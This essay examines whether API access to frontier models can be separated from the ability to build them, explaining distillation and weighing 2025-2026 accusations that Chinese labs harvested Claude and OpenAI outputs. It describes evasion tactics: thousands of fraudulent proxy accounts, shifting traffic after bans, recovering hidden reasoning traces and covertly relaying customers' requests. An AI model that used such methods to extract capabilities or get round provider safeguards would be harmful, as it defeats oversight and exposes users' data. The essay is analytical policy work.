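# Distillation of Frontier AI Models Through API Outputs: Can Access to Outputs Be Kept Apart from the Ability to Develop Models?

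## What distillation is, and what an output-only tier is meant to withhold

Distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to fit the abilities of a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one, and AI companies still do this routinely. Since early 2025 it has also been the subject of a commercial and diplomatic dispute, which began when OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' reasoning without permission. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would let certain countries use a powerful model while denying them the means to build one. These proposals only work if using a model does not give a country the means to build an equally capable one, and whether it does depends on what developers can learn from the model's answers.

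### How developers build a model and sell access to it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it and repeats. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have over a trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and further train the model without permission.

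van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe training as a pipeline. It starts with pretraining, in which the model works through as much as trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a large commercial model this can take months, and the result is good at continuing text but not especially good at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning follows: further training on a much smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. It typically takes minutes to hours. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts at a task, a checker scores them (a program that tests whether the code compiles, say), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

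Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Developers usually hide the full trace from customers, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), because it is very useful for training other people's models.

Customers of a closed model have no access to its weights. Their software sends requests to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API) and receives text in return. A request and its answer together are called an exchange, the unit providers use to count suspicious traffic. Most of the models discussed here are frontier models, meaning the most capable general models at a given time.

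### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Hinton and his colleagues noticed that the probabilities a good classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between them reflects which classes the network treats as similar. An ordinary training label lacks this information because it contains only the right answer.

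The difficulty is that such small probabilities barely influence training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each possible output i, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature T:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary calculation. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and brings the unlikely outputs into view. Take a teacher with only three words to choose from and logits of 8, 4 and 0:

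| Word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

The student trains to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = w · T² · [ −Σᵢ pᵢ(T) ln qᵢ(T) ] + (1 − w) · [ −ln q_c(1) ]

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and c for the correct answer. The first bracket measures how badly the student matches the teacher's softened distribution, and the second measures how badly it predicts the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the second. Softening scales the first bracket's training signal by about 1/T², so multiplying by T² keeps the two parts in proportion when someone changes the temperature.

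Suppose one student has learned the teacher's logits exactly, and another has swapped the logits for truck and carrot (8, 0, 4). Both give "car" a probability of 98.2%, so the second bracket, which depends only on the label, is 0.018 for both. The first bracket does distinguish them. At T = 4 it is 0.83 for the student with the correct logits and 0.99 for the one with the swapped logits, so training moves the latter's probabilities for truck and carrot towards the teacher's.

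Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because it had learned to rate threes as too improbable overall. After the researchers raised the one number that controlled this overall rating, choosing the value that worked best on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned about them from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. These networks were tiny by present standards, but they show that a full set of probabilities can carry a lot of information.

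### Learning from the teacher's text

An API customer normally gets none of this. Most frontier models do not expose their logits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, treats generated text as the only thing available from models such as GPT-5 or Claude. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the internal activations, which some methods also copy, are also unavailable.

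What remains is to treat the teacher's text as a set of example answers and fine-tune on it. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out this version for machine translation: run the teacher over the training sentences, keep its translations, and train the student on those as if they were the reference translations. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

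L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. van Duijn and colleagues show how the two versions connect. When only text is visible, the teacher's distribution over possible next tokens collapses into certainty about the one token that the teacher happened to produce.

In the three-word example, a customer who receives only text will usually get "car". At the ordinary temperature, "truck" appears about once in 55 answers and "carrot" about once in 3,000. The customer can therefore estimate the distribution by asking many times, but this is slow and they pay for each answer. Someone with access to the probabilities would see all three at once.

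Long answers make up for much of what a student model loses by training without the teacher's probabilities. The loss would be heavy for a classifier with three outputs, but a worked solution of several thousand tokens shows a whole method, including the order of the steps and the checks along the way, and a student can learn from that text alone. This is a problem for anyone designing access to a model, because a provider can switch off the probabilities and lose few customers, but it can't withhold the text, which is the service it sells.

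Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for the modern practice, since the 2015 technique is impossible through an API. But people now commonly use "distillation" for both.

Neither form is improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a public accusation against three Chinese companies, describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Lambert thinks internal distillation largely explains why Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. The dispute is over authorisation. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company, or when an open model's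 licence permits it. Training on a closed model's answers against the provider's terms is unauthorised. Anthropic calls such distillation "illicit", the Forum calls it "adversarial", and three US security agencies call it "malicious" in an advisory covered by Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Forum also concedes that every collection method on its list has benign uses. A request for a carefully explained proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematics student or from someone assembling a training set.

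### A class of members who only use the model

Suppose several governments build a frontier model together. The core members pay for the training, oversee it and share control of the weights. The outer members form an output-only tier. They may send requests to the model and receive answers, but they take no part in training and don't see the weights or methods.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an early form of the split between developing AI and benefiting from it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A single institution would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, a global moratorium would bind everyone else, and the signatories would share the benefits equitably. William MacAskill gives much more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. (AGI, artificial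 general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) His founding members are the United States, four of its intelligence partners, and a few countries that the chip supply chain depends on. A country outside the project is "in good standing" if it agrees to stop training frontier models. In return, it gets cheap, restricted API access, a share of the equity, and a commitment that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade.

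MacAskill wants the project to hold at least a short monopoly on development, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it and can secure the weights more easily. But a country shut out altogether has strong reason to steal the weights or race to build its own models, perhaps cutting corners on safety. API access is part of what would give such a country something to lose. Offering it seems to concede little, because on its face it lets the country use the models without giving it the weights or the means to develop its own.

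The arrangement would disadvantage the outer members. MacAskill admits that such a small founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. A country that has given up frontier training would also rely on others for a service it could not replace.

His model is Intelsat, the international body that set up and ran the global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its members received access to technical information as well as satellite service and returns on their investment. They were therefore not an output-only tier, which makes Intelsat a weaker precedent here than it first appears. In the forum discussion of that report, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one contributor suggests that an AGI project could share only some kinds of information, with the weights encrypted and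 divided among the founders. The same contributor is not sure that preventing the spread of the technology is straightforwardly desirable, and expects that membership would remove much of a country's incentive to develop frontier AI separately.

Distillation threatens this bargain because the outer member lawfully receives, as its reward for cooperating, the same material that a distiller collects. A limit on computing power might not prevent distillation either. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permission for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, but fine-tuning an openly published model on the project's answers would take a small fraction of the computation that pretraining does. A country could therefore plausibly stay far below the threshold, unless the treaty also counted the computation used to train the published model.

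### Copying a model and being able to build the next one

To call an output-only tier a contradiction in terms is to confuse two things an outer member might gain. One is a copy of a capability, a student model that does roughly what the teacher does today on some range of tasks. The other is development capability, the means to build frontier models and keep improving them, which takes weights, training data and methods, computing power and skilled people.

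An outer member might collect a million answers to programming problems and fine-tune an open model on them. If this works, the member has a model that is good at similar problems. When the project releases a better model six months later, the member can collect another million answers and copy that one too, but again somewhat late. To get ahead of the project, or even to keep up after the project cuts off its access, the member needs everything else on the list.

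Lambert, writing in Interconnects, gives a technical reason to think the gap is real. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and another model's answers cannot replace them, so the student's owner still needs its own chips and training system. Distillation also takes skill. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and van Duijn and colleagues describe small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's elaborate reasoning.

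Still, the two are not fully separate. Lambert also calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method in a researcher's daily work on models, and treats buying answers as a way to get more computing power without owning it. That makes API access an input to development for an organisation that already has the other inputs. The Sonnet case also suggests that a student need not remain weaker than its teacher. Once trained, the student can generate the data for its own successor. Van Duijn and colleagues put this loop at the centre of their account of synthetic data, along with its risks to the stability of training. How much this helps a competitor is disputed. It probably helps a country with no AI industry least and a country already near the frontier most, and the second is the one a project would worry about most.

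The purpose of the tier determines which of the two losses a project should fear. If the project wants to keep a lead so that the core members can slow down, it may be able to tolerate copies that lag behind and become outdated. If it wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, any copy with that ability is a failure. The copy may even be worse than the original model, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

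## Judging the accusations from DeepSeek onwards

No group of governments has yet run an output-only tier, but AI companies have tried something close to one for years. They sell a model's answers and forbid customers to train competing models on them. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused eight Chinese companies of training competing models on those answers despite the ban.

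To prove such a charge, an accuser has to show that the company sent the requests, kept the answers, and trained a particular model on them. The public evidence is fairly good on where the requests came from but much weaker on what the companies trained, partly because the accusers publish little of their evidence and partly because a provider normally sees only the requests and its own answers.

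### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model, and DeepSeek had reported that V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only $5.6 million to train. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation. Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI had given no proof.

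Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported the one concrete observation. In autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw individuals they believed might be linked to DeepSeek take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. This attribution is weak, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. The Decoder reported that Microsoft and OpenAI blocked suspicious accounts at the time. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in a Fox interview that OpenAI had evidence against DeepSeek.

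These accusations all trace back to OpenAI and its partner, and so, in large part, does the first official finding. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Claims Journal (2025) noted that the committee was citing testimony from OpenAI. Calcalist quoted a passage from the report about DeepSeek employees getting round the guardrails of OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, which also draws on that testimony. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped the "highly likely" and presented the conclusion as fact. A year later, in testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) cited the committee's own conclusion and added that independent reporting had corroborated it.

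DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper with the referees' comments. The DeepSeek researchers wrote that V3's base model had learned only from web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. They conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. They also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature's reporters that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other groups' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without such examples.

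This statement is more specific than anything the accusers had published by then, and it addresses the most important part of the charge. But it covers only the base model's pretraining and R1's reasoning examples, and does not explain the traffic that Microsoft reported. The two accounts could both be true, for example if someone at DeepSeek collected OpenAI's answers in 2024 to compare models, or to train something other than R1. Referees can't settle this, because they judge a paper by what is reported in it and do not inspect the training set.

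### The first counts, in February 2026

OpenAI sent the House committee a further memo in February 2026. In the passages that Tech Digest took from Reuters, OpenAI described accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" that reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. It said employees had also written code to collect the outputs for distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a Bloomberg report on the same memo, adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to try to "free-ride" on American laboratories. By tying the accounts to employees, OpenAI made a firmer claim than its earlier one about individuals who might be linked to DeepSeek.

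Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its own report on 12 February. The report described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make the Gemini model reveal its reasoning, but did not name the company responsible.

On 23 February, Anthropic became the first provider to publish counts by company. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which had dominated the dispute for a year, accounted for less than 1% of that total.

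Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the requests came through proxy services, intermediaries that resell access through their own accounts. To identify who was sending them, Anthropic compared network addresses across accounts and examined the requests' metadata and the infrastructure they passed through. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts behind the DeepSeek campaign sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap.

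The MiniMax case is the most persuasive of these. Anthropic says that it found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic was not searching its logs to explain a finished product. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That proves little by itself, since many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. But it looks more like a company gathering training data when combined with the volume, the narrow range of tasks and the timing.

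Still, Anthropic published its conclusions but not the metadata, so nobody outside the company can repeat the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since the accused are its competitors and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. It maintained that people wrongly take Chinese laboratories' progress as a sign that the controls fail, when much of that progress came from American models. These interests are a reason to be careful with Anthropic's interpretation, but less of a reason to doubt its counts, because it reflects badly on the company that 24,000 fraudulent accounts got through its checks.

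A joint AI project would have difficulty using this kind of evidence. Anthropic can close an account whenever it is confident enough, but a project that wanted to penalise a member state would have to convince other governments, including some friendly with the accused. It could hardly do that without sharing the logs.

### From the White House memo to Kimi K3

In April 2026 the US government adopted the accusation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that coordinated campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. He argued that foreign companies could then release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses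 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies accused in a later State Department cable. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February and given roughly the same number of accounts, so it is hard to tell how far the government relied on its own information.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the e-commerce and technology group that makes the Qwen models. In a letter of 10 June to two senators on the Banking Committee, which was about to hold a hearing on AI, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It attributed them to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. The letter became public through a Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly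 extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters. Spread evenly, the exchanges average about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed, so the campaign becomes visible only when someone groups the accounts together.

The White House made its most specific charge on 22 July. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's newest public model, to build Kimi K3, and had developed an internal platform for switching between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment.

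Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically on X that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post and several experts who called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

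Xian's argument rules out that Moonshot built K3 from the ground up on Fable's answers, but not that it used them late in training. Pretraining a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, takes far longer than two weeks. Distillation through an API, however, usually happens in supervised fine-tuning, a late stage that can take hours. A company with a nearly finished model could collect answers in the first week of July and train on them in the second. The window may also have been wider than 15 days. Reuters reported in June that Anthropic had disabled its latest Mythos and Fable models worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted them on 12 June, which implies that some customers had been using a Fable model before then.

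Beijing rejected the charge and insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Doubts also came from the American side, where Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, as thinking that distillation cannot explain away K3's performance. His point is about how much distillation helped. Moonshot could still have distilled Fable, even if it owed most of K3's performance to its own work.

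### The joint advisory and Beijing's answer

On 8 September three American agencies published a much longer list of accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses outside China) of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies list the American models each company used and the skills it sought. They also repeat the claim about K3, writing that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train it. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

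The document is weaker evidence than its detail makes it seem. In the entry on DeepSeek, the agencies do not explain how they know what the company took, and the only source they footnote is DeepSeek's own technical report on V3, which they cite for the training cost.

The dates in that entry are also inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released after that, in February and May 2025. It also includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, so nobody outside the companies could have distilled those three by "mid-2025". Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available to the public, under the names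 the agencies use, when DeepSeek was training the original R1.

DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those and given the wrong period. In that case, most of the list has no bearing on the original R1, the model that started the dispute. Moonshot's list also has oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone build on the model, and it counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. Most likely, the agencies collected records of which models each company had used over a long period and attached them too loosely to particular products. The advisory is therefore decent evidence that the agencies believe these companies ran large campaigns, but poor evidence that a given student model was trained on a given teacher's outputs.

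The agencies go further and conclude from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. This does not follow, because a company can send millions of requests and still make most of its progress by other means. The agencies are more careful about the role of the Chinese state, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that the agencies allege awareness rather than direction, and that they describe even awareness only as likely.

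None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web, and Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. China's Foreign and Commerce ministries replied the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, credited China's progress to technological self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making untrue accusations, as Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), but most of its statement defends distillation. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that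 Washington is protecting a monopoly. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

The complaint about double standards has some force, since American laboratories distil too and built their own models largely on other people's writing. It has less force as a reply to this charge. Many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow distillation, and DeepSeek expressly allows it for R1, so an American company that trains on R1's outputs has permission. The ministry did not claim that the accused companies had permission from Anthropic or OpenAI, and it did not deny that they had sent the requests.

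### Anthropic's September counts

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a 154-page report on misuse of Claude. It attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories with high confidence. Five of them also appear in the agencies' advisory: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. The report adds Xiaomi and SenseTime but does not name StepFun, which the advisory does. The table compares the report's new counts with the earlier ones. Anthropic gives every total as a minimum, and the daily averages are those totals divided by the number of days in the period.

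| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | not given | 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
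| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's two figures both cover 1 May to 5 June, so adding them to get 180 million would count those weeks twice. Only the last nine days of April fall outside the later period. At the June letter's average rate, those days would add about 6 million to the later figure, for a combined total of roughly 157 million.

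If about 23 million of the exchanges in the June letter fell in May and early June, the two figures together imply that the remaining 128 million came over the next eight weeks, at about 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which fits the first explanation. It also says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

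The exchange counts are not good measures of how much training data each company obtained, because exchanges can serve many purposes and some could be much more useful to a developer than others. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and in most of them Zhipu was using Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already harvested. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers. Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and also used Claude to help build the software for its own model development.

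Requests are harder to attribute when laboratories share proxy services. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February it had described a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An account linked to Alibaba may therefore carry requests that aren't Alibaba's, so the accuracy of the totals depends on how well Anthropic sorted individual requests. Anthropic does not describe its sorting in enough detail for anyone to judge this.

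In its September report, Anthropic goes beyond the earlier accusations by stating that Alibaba turned the harvested traces into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider can't normally see what a customer trains, but Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If Alibaba's developers did similar work through Claude, their requests could have contained the code, the file names and the purpose of the data. Anthropic does not say that this is how it knows about Qwen, but such requests would explain how a provider could learn about training from its own logs. They would also make this part of the case stronger than anything one could infer from volume.

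The evidence against MiniMax is more circumstantial this time. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that conceals the connection. Because the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that its purpose is to harvest customers' exchanges. That may be right, but a Chinese reseller interested only in profit would also focus on the models that its customers can't buy openly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. A company can get transcripts this way without ever sending the provider a request itself. Anthropic gives no count for either company.

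The report also bears on the year's most prominent accusation, the White House's charge about Kimi K3. Fable is Anthropic's own model, so Anthropic should be well placed to notice if Moonshot had been collecting its outputs. Yet Anthropic says that the campaigns it attributes targeted its Opus models, and its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Anthropic has therefore not publicly confirmed the White House's charge, but its report does not refute Kratsios either. Anthropic notes that Moonshot also obtained reasoning traces "through other means", and the government may know things that Anthropic does not.

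Anthropic also reports no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. It may have missed some, but the contrast is still relevant to an output-only tier, which would open the project's model to the customers a restricted release keeps out.

### Customers whose requests went to Claude

Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that appeared to be mainly in Singapore and Japan. That is almost 30,000 requests a day, equal to about an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic to Claude over the three months. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

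Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar but was more selective about whose requests it passed on. It identified people using its models through outside coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Both companies also found a way to recover full reasoning traces that Anthropic withholds from customers. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to produce training data, though Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed users Claude's answers.

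This lets a laboratory give its customers better answers than its own model might have given, and collect real problems with a stronger model's solutions attached. Real customers' requests are also more varied than the repetitive prompts that revealed the campaigns in February. In a joint project, an outer member that ran a public chatbot could do the same with its citizens' questions, and its traffic would look like ordinary use because it partly would be.

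The relayed requests contained material that users were very unlikely to have knowingly sent to an American company. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using Kimi and asked it to analyse footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu. An engineer working for a large state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and live credentials from several Chinese companies. Requests relayed through DeepSeek included credentials for a Russian government database and work on a case management system for a Chinese police bureau.

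Examples this specific make it hard to believe that Anthropic was guessing from ordinary proxy traffic. They show at least that sensitive requests from Chinese and Russian users reached Claude. The claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent these requests, and did so secretly, rest on further inference. Anthropic describes how DeepSeek sorted its incoming requests but does not explain how it could see this step, which would normally happen on DeepSeek's own servers. Anthropic is also inconsistent about consent. It writes that the engineer at the state enterprise had no way of knowing about the relaying, but elsewhere admits that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

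Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the report, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, opened an investigation, which The Information first reported in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of it. The regulator summoned all seven laboratories and then concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek, writes Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. Sputnik adds that officials visited the two companies' offices and questioned executives and staff, out of concern that military, police and corporate data had reached the United States. When Stan wrote on 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented publicly.

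The investigation does not by itself confirm the accusations, and it may have had a diplomatic purpose. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, suggests that it was a conciliatory gesture before Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump. But the regulator can demand the companies' server logs, which no American accuser can do, and it has no interest in helping Anthropic's case. If it found that customers' data had gone to Claude, that would be the best confirmation yet that the two companies had used the model on a large scale. Such a finding might not reveal what they trained on Claude's answers, because the regulator is asking where Chinese data went.

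## Listing the ways outputs feed model development

According to Anthropic, the companies it accused collected Claude's answers and also had it grade, rewrite, set problems and write software. Each of these uses helps at a different stage of building a model. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation works only as part of a larger training pipeline. It can let a developer speed up or skip some phases, but it cannot copy an entire model. Anyone designing an output-only tier therefore needs to know which phases a customer can cover by querying the model and what the customer must still supply. The table lists six routes by which outputs feed model development. "Owner" means the company or country that trains the student model.

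| Route | What the owner asks for | What it keeps | Where this enters training | What the owner must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Solutions to a set of problems | Problems with answers that pass a check | Supervised fine-tuning | Problems, checks, a model to train, some chips |
| Reasoning traces | Solutions with the steps written out | The steps and the answer | Supervised fine-tuning, usually before reinforcement learning | The same, plus a way to get steps that providers hide |
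| Grading | Scores or rankings of attempts | The scores | Reinforcement learning | The attempts, the training system, most of the computing |
| Tasks and test environments | Problems, tests, simulated workplaces | Tasks that work and are hard enough | Mostly reinforcement learning | The attempts, and machines to run the tests |
| Cleaning data | Filtering and rewriting of existing text | The improved text | Any stage | The raw data and a standard of quality |
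| Engineering | Code, repairs, experiments | Software and results | No stage directly, but it runs all of them | Chips, research goals, judgement of the results |

### Answers and reasoning that the student copies

Suppose an outer member of a joint project wants its own model to program better. One of its practice tasks is to write a function that takes a list of room bookings, each with a start and end hour, and merges any that overlap or touch. Bookings for 9–11 and 10–12 should become 9–12.

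The member sends this task to the project's model four times and gets four programs. The member can run each program against tests, so it doesn't need to trust them. The tests cover an empty list, bookings in the wrong order, two bookings that touch, and a short booking inside a long one. Three programs pass every test. The fourth always takes the end time of whichever booking starts later, so it turns 9–17 and 10–11 into 9–11 and loses six hours. The member deletes that program and stores the task with one of the three that passed.

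This pair becomes one row in a fine-tuning set, and the member repeats the process for perhaps a million other tasks. The member has to supply the tasks, the tests and a model to start from.

The owner can also choose which behaviour to copy. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Claude would not normally answer that way, but it could write such replies on request, and a developer needs only the replies to fine-tune a model.

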